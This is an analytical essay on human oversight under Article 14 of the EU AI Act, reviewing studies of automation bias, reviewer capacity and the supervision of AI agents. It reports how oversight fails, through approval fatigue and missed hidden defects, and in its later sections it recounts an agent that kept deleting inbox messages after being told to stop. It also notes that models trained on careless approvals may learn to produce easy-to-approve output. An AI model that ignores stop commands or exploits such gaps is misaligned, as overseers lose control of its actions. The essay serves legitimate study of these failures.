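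Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova argue that confidence estimates would help providers comply with Article 14, since overseers could see which answers are likely to be wrong. But estimating confidence takes more computing. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as adversarial testing. A developer that needs 4 × 10^24 operations to train one model would need 2 × 10^25 to train five for a confidence estimate, and could cross the threshold by trying to make its product easier to oversee.

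The dilemma is real, but it arises in fairly few cases. The threshold counts computing used for training, so running a finished model twenty times costs money but does not move the model closer to it. Further training would not worsen the legal status of a developer already above the threshold. For most recruitment tools, the harder problem is getting a meaningful confidence estimate for free text.

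### Does Article 14 require an explanation?

On one reading of Article 14, an overseer has to understand why the model produced an output, because nobody can correctly interpret a recommendation without knowing what it is based on. Providers of generative systems would then have serious difficulty complying, since no available tool reliably shows why a model produced an output. On the other reading, an overseer can judge an output against outside evidence without knowing how the model produced it, as a recruiter does by comparing a summary with the application. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* cites the researcher Johannes Walter, who describes oversight at its most basic as the ability to intervene or overrule. Article 14(4) clearly requires more than that.

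Point (a) best supports the demanding reading, because it requires overseers to "properly understand" the system's relevant capacities and limitations. That could include knowing that a tool responds to an applicant's age or to the style of a cover letter. But these are general properties of the system, which a provider can establish by testing the tool on many applications and describe in the instructions without explaining any particular result.

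Point (c) is about interpreting individual outputs, not the model. Interpreting a score correctly means knowing what it measures and how often it is wrong. In the text published by the European Commission, overseers are to take into account, "for example", the interpretation tools and methods available, so such tools are one aid among several. The reference to available tools makes the provider's task easier, but it does not excuse output that nobody can interpret correctly.

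The remaining points fit the outside-evidence reading better. Point (b) concerns automation bias, which a fluent but false explanation could make worse. Under point (d), the overseer must be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation", and a missing licence is enough reason to do so, regardless of how the model produced the output. The overseer can also use the stop button in point (e) without an explanation. The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, covers the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the deployer's decision, but does not mention the model's internal workings.

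The wording therefore favours the view that outside evidence can be enough, but only where it exists. An application can show whether a candidate has a licence, but not whether the tool ranked her lower because of her age, which matters because paragraph 2 makes protecting fundamental rights one of the aims of oversight. The provider can often answer this causal question without looking inside the model, by changing only the age and rerunning the tool. It needs many reruns because outputs vary between runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also stresses. If the tool recommends the younger version in 41 of 50 runs and the older one in 27 of 50, chance is an unlikely explanation. Changing the birth date is rarely enough, since graduation years and career length also reveal age. The provider therefore needs carefully matched applications, and cannot leave the test to a recruiter who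 has only an afternoon for it.

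## Do people catch the errors of generative models?

Outside evidence protects an applicant only if the overseer looks at it and draws the right conclusion. In experiments, people who check the output of generative models catch some errors but miss many others, even after training. Automation bias explains much of this. But people also reject good output, and in several trials the model alone scored at least as well as people working with it. Measures that help overseers miss fewer errors can also lead them to reject more good output, and vice versa.

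### Trained physicians and planted errors

Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can write cases with known answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians could consult ordinary medical sources and recommendations from ChatGPT. Half got its unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

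Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing each physician's group. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given sound advice and 76.1% in the group given flawed advice.

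These averages probably understate the harm from each error. The second group also had sound advice on three cases, so if both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the errors could not mislead the rest.

All the physicians in the trial had access to a chatbot and had been trained, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none or how much the training helped. Flawed advice still misled some physicians after 20 hours of training, and few employers will give their recruiters that much.

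*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial that tried to adjust physicians' trust. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and this time everyone's advice contained errors in three of them. One group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average from three other language models.

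The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues therefore probably help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the trial can't separate the effect of the general figure from that of the traffic light. Some of the benefit may also have come from the other models detecting the error rather than from physicians checking more carefully. That would still be useful, but planted errors are easier to detect than those that occur in practice, because the rating models were unlikely to share a mistake that a researcher had inserted but may well share one that ChatGPT makes on its own.

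### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A more obvious safeguard is to show people the sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches medical texts and answers dermatology questions with the relevant passages attached. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone first, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own.

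Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they disagreed with CORA, however, what they did depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported it:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---:|---:|
| CORA was right and the physician was wrong: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
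| CORA was wrong and the physician was right: physician kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The bottom row matters most for oversight, but it rests on only 48 decisions. The confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from about 17% to 53%, though chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A bigger problem is that Chanda and colleagues did not vary citation quality at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined both to call the source supportive and to switch. The experiment also had no group that saw the answers without citations, so it can't show that citations made physicians more gullible overall.

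The result is still a warning for providers who rely on links to sources. These physicians had to rate each citation before they could continue, yet they read passages on the right disease or drug and took them as proof of a wrong answer. A recruiter could make the same mistake with a real quotation that does not establish a candidate's qualification. The risk is probably smaller for a simple fact such as a licence than for a diagnosis, which takes several steps of reasoning from the passage.

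### The kinds of error people notice

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger experiment, with 2,784 participants. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025), which describes the experiment, shares its title with the paper on automated judges of software code. Participants saw tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, basing the wrong ones on errors that language models had made on such tables. They counted only the last seven of the ten tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

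Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as one digit mistaken for another, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions, although those definitions were at the bottom of every screen. People were reasonably good at comparing but poor at interpreting. A recruiter will probably notice a wrong graduation year more often than a previous job that looks relevant but does not meet the stated requirement.

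Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also challenged fewer correct figures. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The paper presents the extra step mainly as harmful, which is fair only if missing an error is worse than rejecting a correct figure. In hiring it often is, so providers should be wary of requiring people to fill in a form when they override the system.

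### Invented cases in court filings

Court filings give some idea of how often real errors get through at work, which experiments with planted errors can't show. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions about material that generative AI invented, usually citations of cases that do not exist. It goes back to Mata v. Avianca, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer had relied on case law fabricated by ChatGPT.

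Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the total had reached about 712 decisions by December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. According to the legal technology vendor Vaquill, the database listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

An invented case is among the easiest errors to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database can search for it. Lawyers also have a strong reason to check, since judges can penalize them. Yet many of these filers probably did not check at all, unlike the physicians who studied CORA's sources and drew the wrong conclusion. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents reduce the problem, but they still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Handling Hallucinations* also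 mentions new court rules that require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

The database can't be used to calculate the share of errors that people catch, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented cases lawyers deleted before filing. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a beSpacific blog entry, quotes Charlotin's warning that he tracks court decisions, not all fake citations. The total has grown partly because AI use has grown. The database also includes people who represented themselves, so Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, had to exclude them to study lawyers.

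Other field evidence is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared notes from physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes from those who did not, to check whether physicians had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. Software could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence that physicians noticed the chatbot's errors, because a few adopted mistakes would hardly change the notes overall.

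### Why fluent text and rare errors weaken checking

Automation bias is much older than language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a classic review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and explained the bias in terms of attention. Checking a machine competes with a person's other tasks, and people are most likely to skip it under heavy mental load.

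Fluent text probably makes this worse. Readers often take surface faults, such as clumsy grammar or inconsistent formatting, as a sign that the writer was careless and the content needs checking. A language model writes equally well whether or not its statements are true, so readers lose this signal. The participants in *Bias in the Loop* did best on visible slips, which a good language model seldom makes.

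There is little direct evidence for this explanation, however. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that confident language increases automation bias but found no study that tested this directly. Automation bias can also be severe without any fluent text. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Since a suggested category alone can mislead radiologists this often, a provider can't solve the problem just by making a model's prose less polished.

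Generative models also leave less of the work to the reader. Pak and colleagues divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and specifying the action, and note that generative AI automates all four at once. A recruiter who reads CVs with a search tool still learns what is in them, but one who receives a finished assessment has no knowledge of the applicant to check it against.

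Sterz and colleagues note that people learn to be careless in checking a system that seldom fails. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

Trust may take time to build. In *Bias in the Loop*, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no clear difference, but three examples are very few compared with months of use. Most of these experiments also had much higher error rates than buyers would accept in a product. ChatGPT's advice was wrong in half the cases in the second Qazi trial, and 12 of the 40 mammogram suggestions after the opening set were wrong. People who see one error in a hundred outputs may well do worse at catching errors than the participants did.

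### When people make a better system worse

An overseer can also do harm by overruling a system that was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which puts results from different tasks on a common scale:

g ≈ (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

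On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a gain of 0.46 from adding the AI when people were better, and a loss of 0.54 from adding people when the AI was better.

A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI. It used AI agents to find and code 420 papers with 1,955 results. People with AI clearly outperformed people alone, with a g of 0.53. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a gap of 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the combination's average score would beat only about 36% of the better performer's scores.

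These averages combine experiments with very different results, and few of the experiments tested the AI alone. The human audits of the automated coding covered just 30 papers at each stage. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is also a hard test, because chance partly determines which one comes out ahead in a given experiment, and an employer often doesn't know beforehand which one it will be. Still, the 2024 and 2026 analyses reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different experiments.

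Trials with physicians have had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

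One possible explanation was that the physicians did not know how to use the model well, so Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), built a version that compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's and commented on the differences. The 70 clinicians in the trial averaged 75% without AI, 82% if they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 85% if they saw the AI's answer first. This version therefore helped clinicians considerably, but neither group that used it scored significantly differently from the AI alone, which averaged 87%.

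Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe another trial, on treatment decisions. Physicians with GPT-4 did better than physicians without it but took longer, and again they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. The CORA experiment fits this pattern, since its reported figures imply that CORA answered about 87% of a subset of the questions correctly. Physicians might therefore have scored higher than their 82.6% if they had simply copied its answers.

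In most of these trials, the physician had to produce an answer and could use the AI's help. An overseer has the narrower job of letting the output stand unless there is a reason to object. Someone who only rejects summaries that contradict the application can improve a very accurate tool, even if their own summaries would have been worse. The trials are therefore stronger evidence against letting overseers redo the model's work than against oversight itself, and they do not establish that Article 14 makes high-risk systems worse.

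The trials also used exam-like cases whose answers experts could grade, whereas nobody has an answer key for which of 400 applicants deserve an interview. A tool can be right more often than recruiters and still make most of its mistakes about one group, such as older applicants. That matters because Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. But a provider that claims human review makes a tool safer should also test the tool without review, because otherwise the provider can't know whether the reviewers help.

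### A duty to make people aware of the bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provision does not require overseers to be free of the bias. To their knowledge, it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no others, although overseers have them. Algorithm aversion, for example, makes people trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

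On the weakest reading of Article 14, a provider can comply by putting a notice in the instructions. The first Qazi trial suggests this would achieve little, since physicians with 20 hours of training still followed bad advice. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In their view, providers must take measures that make the bias less likely and check whether they work. This seems the better interpretation, although "remain aware" is odd wording for a law meant to reduce errors.

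The duty also falls on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions but not other factors that matter, such as fatigue, workload, staffing and accountability. The deployer controls these, but Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 26 together with the provider's duty, so that the deployer has to deal with the causes it controls.

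Enforcement would be difficult even then. One wrong decision proves very little, because careful recruiters also make mistakes, and showing a bias normally takes many decisions or an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of past decisions. Time stamps may be weaker evidence than they seem. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on items they got right and on items they got wrong, though those who spent longer on the whole task did somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

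A court would also need to know what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that treats a hiring tool as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75% and the tool fails. But the groups differ by only one person, and the employer may reasonably consider the result fair. The provider's threshold is also not binding under EU discrimination law. If the recruiter accepts this shortlist, it is hard to tell whether that was automation bias or sound judgement.

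The duty could also lead providers to warn too much. A provider worried about liability might express so many doubts about its own product that recruiters overrule good recommendations, and applicants would suffer from the mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore have the harmonised standards (European technical standards that give companies a presumption of compliance) refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI in general. The standards would then also cover people who overrule AI too often, and the requirements could change with the evidence. However, the research findings conflict on many points, so companies would have some freedom to pick the ones they like.

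### Carnat's objection to Article 14

*Human, all too human* (Carnat, 2024) is more pessimistic and deals specifically with language models. The usual response to hallucination, or fluent but factually wrong text, is to make the model more accurate and have a person check for the remaining errors. Carnat argues that greater accuracy can make this check less effective, because people tend to treat a system that talks like a person as if it were one, and they trust it more when it makes fewer mistakes. Article 14 then relies on a person whose judgement the technology has already weakened. Carnat compares Article 14 with the "meaningful" human intervention that data protection law requires and concludes that Article 14 does not adequately address automation bias.

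Dell'Acqua's recruiters did check a better tool less carefully, which supports the first part of this argument. But catching a smaller share of errors does not necessarily mean more harm if the model also makes far fewer of them. Carnat's paradox is serious mainly when the remaining errors are severe, or when an employer counts on its recruiters to catch them.

The conclusion about Article 14 is harder to accept in full. Carnat proposes better AI literacy, a level of automation that suits the use, interfaces that make people think before they accept an answer, and accountability for every company in the chain. Article 14 doesn't spell out most of these measures, but it does require systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. That duty allows for the proposals on automation and interfaces, and arguably requires them. Carnat's criticism applies most strongly to a provider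 that relies on the presence of a human reviewer as its only safeguard.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The best-known remedy is to make people record their own judgment first, for instance by hiding a recommendation until the recruiter has done so. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt the habit of accepting an answer automatically. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do.

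Forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 373-participant experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They did particularly little for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that forcing functions can make automation bias worse, and warns that too many alerts fatigue physicians.

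The physician trials are not very encouraging either. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between clinicians who answered first and those who saw the AI first, although their trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. These results are weak evidence of how well clinicians catch errors, because the AI was usually right. The CORA experiment is more relevant. Every physician had committed to an answer beforehand, and those who held the right answer still gave it up in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the wrong one.

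Everett and colleagues also found that clinicians can influence the AI in turn. When the AI saw the clinician's answers first, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. This happened despite instructions to disregard the clinician's answers. A provider that asks recruiters for their view first should therefore keep that view out of the model's input, or the model may agree with them because it has seen their answer.

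Forcing functions take effort, and people dislike them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, users often found the most effective measures against overreliance frustrating or cumbersome. In hiring, it is more realistic to ask recruiters to record a view first on a sample of applications, or on those the tool recommends rejecting, than on all of them.

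In a lighter version, the overseer only has to read the source first. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), by Ashktorab and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 34 employees of a large company answered personnel questions, for example about parental leave, with draft replies from a language model. Half the drafts had no support in the company's documents. Depending on the group, participants wrote their own reply first, read the document first, or saw the sentences most similar to the draft highlighted in colour. The warning in *Who Does What?* is based partly on this experiment, so a provider shouldn't assume that any of the three measures will help without testing it on its own users.

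### Explanations, money and smaller tasks

Explanations do not always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which they did so only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Designers can use this condition to choose which explanations to show. A quotation that shows where an application mentions a licence meets the condition, because reading one line is quicker than searching ten pages. But a recruiter would have to read the whole application to judge a paragraph on why the applicant seems promising, so that kind of explanation fails the condition. Bokov and colleagues mention a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree with its diagnoses more often, even though the explanations contained errors.

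Paying people to be accurate has mostly not worked. In *Bias in the Loop*, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was only 75 pence or because people were already trying their best. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a larger bonus, equal to the raters' hourly pay, did not raise their overall accuracy either, with or without AI assistance. But *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found in an image classification experiment with 180 people that dynamic incentives reduced overreliance and improved results, while static ones led participants to game the system. Nobody seems to have tested such incentives with long texts, and an employer that paid recruiters per error found would have to make sure that they did not invent errors.

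An employer could also choose overseers by their attitude to AI. Among the 1,230 participants in *Bias in the Loop* who had completed an earlier survey on this, those sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also challenged more figures that were correct. But more than half of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so doubting them was usually right. With a tool that errs once in a hundred outputs, the same suspicion would mostly produce false alarms. Sceptics may be better suited to auditing a sample with many errors than to reviewing every file.

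Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than asking people to approve finished answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing participants a model's two best answers helped them when the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. This difference did not appear when participants instead answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answer. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that comparison can't establish the cause.

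This favours a recruitment tool that only finds and quotes evidence, since the recruiter then has no verdict to defer to. The provider would have to measure how often the tool leaves out relevant passages, because a recruiter who sees only the selected passages cannot notice what is missing.

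## What happens when a model produces or does more than people can review?

In most experiments on checking AI output, participants had a few items to review and enough time to do it. At work, a generative model can easily produce more than its overseers have time to read. AI agents make oversight harder because they also act, so a message may go out before an overseer has read it.

### Reviewer time as a limit

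Naito expresses the limit as an inequality in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026):

V × L ≤ C

If reviewing every output would take more time than reviewers have, they can cover only a fraction of the outputs. That fraction is C ÷ (V × L), where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time a reviewer needs for one output at the required depth, and C is the total reviewer time available in that period.

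Suppose a recruitment agency's tool writes 400 candidate reports a day, and a proper review takes six minutes. The agency needs 40 hours of reviewer time a day. If its team has only 30, either 100 reports go unread or the reviewers spend four and a half minutes on each, which looks like full review from the outside. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

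A more accurate model does not necessarily solve the problem. In one of Naito's examples, an agency receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by 50%, because 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

### Why more reviewers only delay overload

If the review work grows by a fixed percentage g every year and capacity stays the same, the time until overload is:

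years = ln(capacity ÷ current work) ÷ ln(1 + g)

If an agency has 40 hours of daily review work and 60 hours of capacity, and the work grows 30% a year, it will run out of capacity in about a year and a half. Doubling capacity to 120 hours extends this to 4.2 years, and every further doubling adds 2.6 years. To last ten years, the agency would need about 550 hours a day, more than nine times its original capacity. Adding nine hours a year to the original 60 doesn't help much either, since the agency would still run out in just under three years. To keep up indefinitely, the team has to grow by at least the same percentage as the work.

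Naito therefore prefers measures that slow the growth of the work, though they are not always better in the short run. Halving the growth rate to 15% would give the agency 2.9 years, less than doubling its team would. Slower growth becomes more valuable the further away overload is, because it multiplies the remaining time, while doubling the team adds a fixed number of years.

The model is theoretical, and Naito calls the inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis". Nobody has measured L or its growth for the kinds of work the model covers, and the 30% figure is only an illustration. Naito developed the model for patent offices, courts and peer review, where anyone may submit material and a person remains accountable for errors. Naito excludes work whose correctness software can check, and work whose volume the institution controls, such as AI-assisted diagnosis by a hospital's fixed staff.

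Employers that use AI to assess job applicants only partly control how much there is to review. They decide how many vacancies to advertise but not how many people apply, and generative AI makes applying easier. Software can check whether a quotation in an assessment appears in the application, but not whether the assessment is fair.

### Three ways to oversee an agent

Agents give people more to review and make late review more harmful. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) describes recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails. These agents are high-risk because they are used in recruitment. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, so Article 14 applies to high-risk agents as it does to other high-risk systems.

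One option is to have a person approve every step. The person must understand what each action will do, how it fits the agent's plan and whether it goes beyond the task. If an agent takes five steps for each of 400 job applicants, the recruiter has 2,000 requests to approve, which would take about 11 hours at 20 seconds each. The requests may also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that programming agents typically show the command they are about to run but not its effect on the user's files. A routine-looking command can start a script that does almost anything.

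Another option is to monitor the agent and interrupt it when necessary. This requires fewer decisions but constant attention, since the overseer has to recognise a mistake as it happens and act before the next step, and agents often work faster than people can read.

Reviewing work afterwards lets the overseer choose when to look, but it can't prevent harm that occurs before the review, and it is difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though the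 repair itself probably accounted for part of the difference.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

Human involvement can still help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents with a person in the loop performed better than fully autonomous ones.

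### How developers oversee agents at work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used software agents. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do, agreeing a plan with it and dividing large tasks into small ones.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, possibly because the tasks were small enough to check at the end. Intervening was unreliable. One developer found that new instructions did not get an agent back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

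Most of the discussion was about reviewing finished work. Developers found it harder to understand code they had not written, and after every correction they felt they had to review all of it again because the agent might have changed something else. In Naito's terms, this raises L. A report that takes six minutes to review takes eighteen if reviewers have to read three versions in full.

Many developers therefore used shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan as an account of what it had done, or taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Relying on tests would have missed every hidden defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. But developers also reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

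These interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews describe how experienced users work but don't show how many errors they catch. A recruiter would probably find it harder to review a model's work, since no test suite can show that a shortlist is fair.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on Claude Code, its programming agent. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they examine plans more closely. (They may also reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design.)

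Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one approval request in each session with a command that looked clearly dangerous but was harmless. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most manual approvals with an automated check.

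In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40% of these seven. They approved a call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21%. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, because a user can welcome a helpful call without having asked for it.

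The whole study took about 11 minutes, so fatigue is unlikely to explain much of this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval can also reflect habit or a wish to keep working. So an employer can't treat a long log of approvals as evidence of oversight.

### Does using agents make people worse overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human review of AI agents gets harder over time. Users must pursue their own goals while following an agent's rapid plans and actions and judging the risks of each. The more work the agent takes over, the less they practise the skills needed to check it. In 1983, psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators of a highly automated system are least prepared to take over when they are most needed. Mitchell and colleagues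 add that developers may train later models on careless approvals, which would reward output that is easy to approve.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, at least within a session. The evidence on lost skills comes partly from self-reports and from research on other kinds of automation. The papers by Mitchell and colleagues and Dhanorkar and colleagues are not fully independent, because the first relies on the second's interviews and Passi co-wrote both.

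One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act as part of a longer plan. This difference explains why agents are harder to oversee, but not why people could not learn to oversee them.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support to the pessimistic view. People with more experience of agents were no better at fixing hidden defects, but people with better programming skills were. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. If the same is true of hiring, an employer should choose overseers who know how to assess applicants, and have them regularly assess applicants without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such exercises, along with breaks and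 rotation between tasks.

### Stopping an agent in a safe state

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to halt a system "in a safe state". For a tool that only writes summaries, this mostly means that no application gets lost. But if a recruiting agent has already sent 80 rejections, closed those 80 files and booked six interviews, stopping it doesn't undo any of those actions.

The stop control must also work reliably. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. A reliable stop control cuts off the agent's access to email and databases, cancels its queued actions and halts any other agents it has started.

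An abrupt halt can cause problems of its own, for example if the agent has rejected an applicant but not yet cancelled her interview. The provider therefore has to plan for each kind of action:

| Action already taken | What the overseer can still do | What the provider should build |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an applicant's record | Restore the earlier version | A log of old values, with related changes grouped so that all or none take effect |
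| Booked an interview | Cancel it and inform the applicant | A list of unfinished tasks for a person to handle |
| Sent a rejection | Send a correction | A delay before sending, or prior approval |
| Sent personal data to another company | Ask the company to delete it | A block on such transfers, or prior approval |

The agent also needs a record of completed actions so that it does not send the same messages again after a restart.

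The Act does not define "safe state". A narrow reading requires only that the agent stop and cause no further harm, while a broader one also requires the provider to make it possible to repair what the agent has done. The narrow reading fits the wording better, because the safe state describes how the system comes to a halt. However, Article 14 separately requires that overseers be able to "reverse" a system's output. A provider whose agent sends final rejections immediately may therefore find that requirement harder to meet than the one for a stop button.

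An employer could easily hold rejections for 24 hours, but the delay protects applicants only if someone checks the messages during that time. The team may again be unable to read all 400.

### Limits on agents and approval of important actions

Firm software limits on what an agent can do are the most dependable remedy, because they work even when nobody is paying attention. But *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents largely lack the strictly enforced, low-effort permission systems that researchers have proposed.

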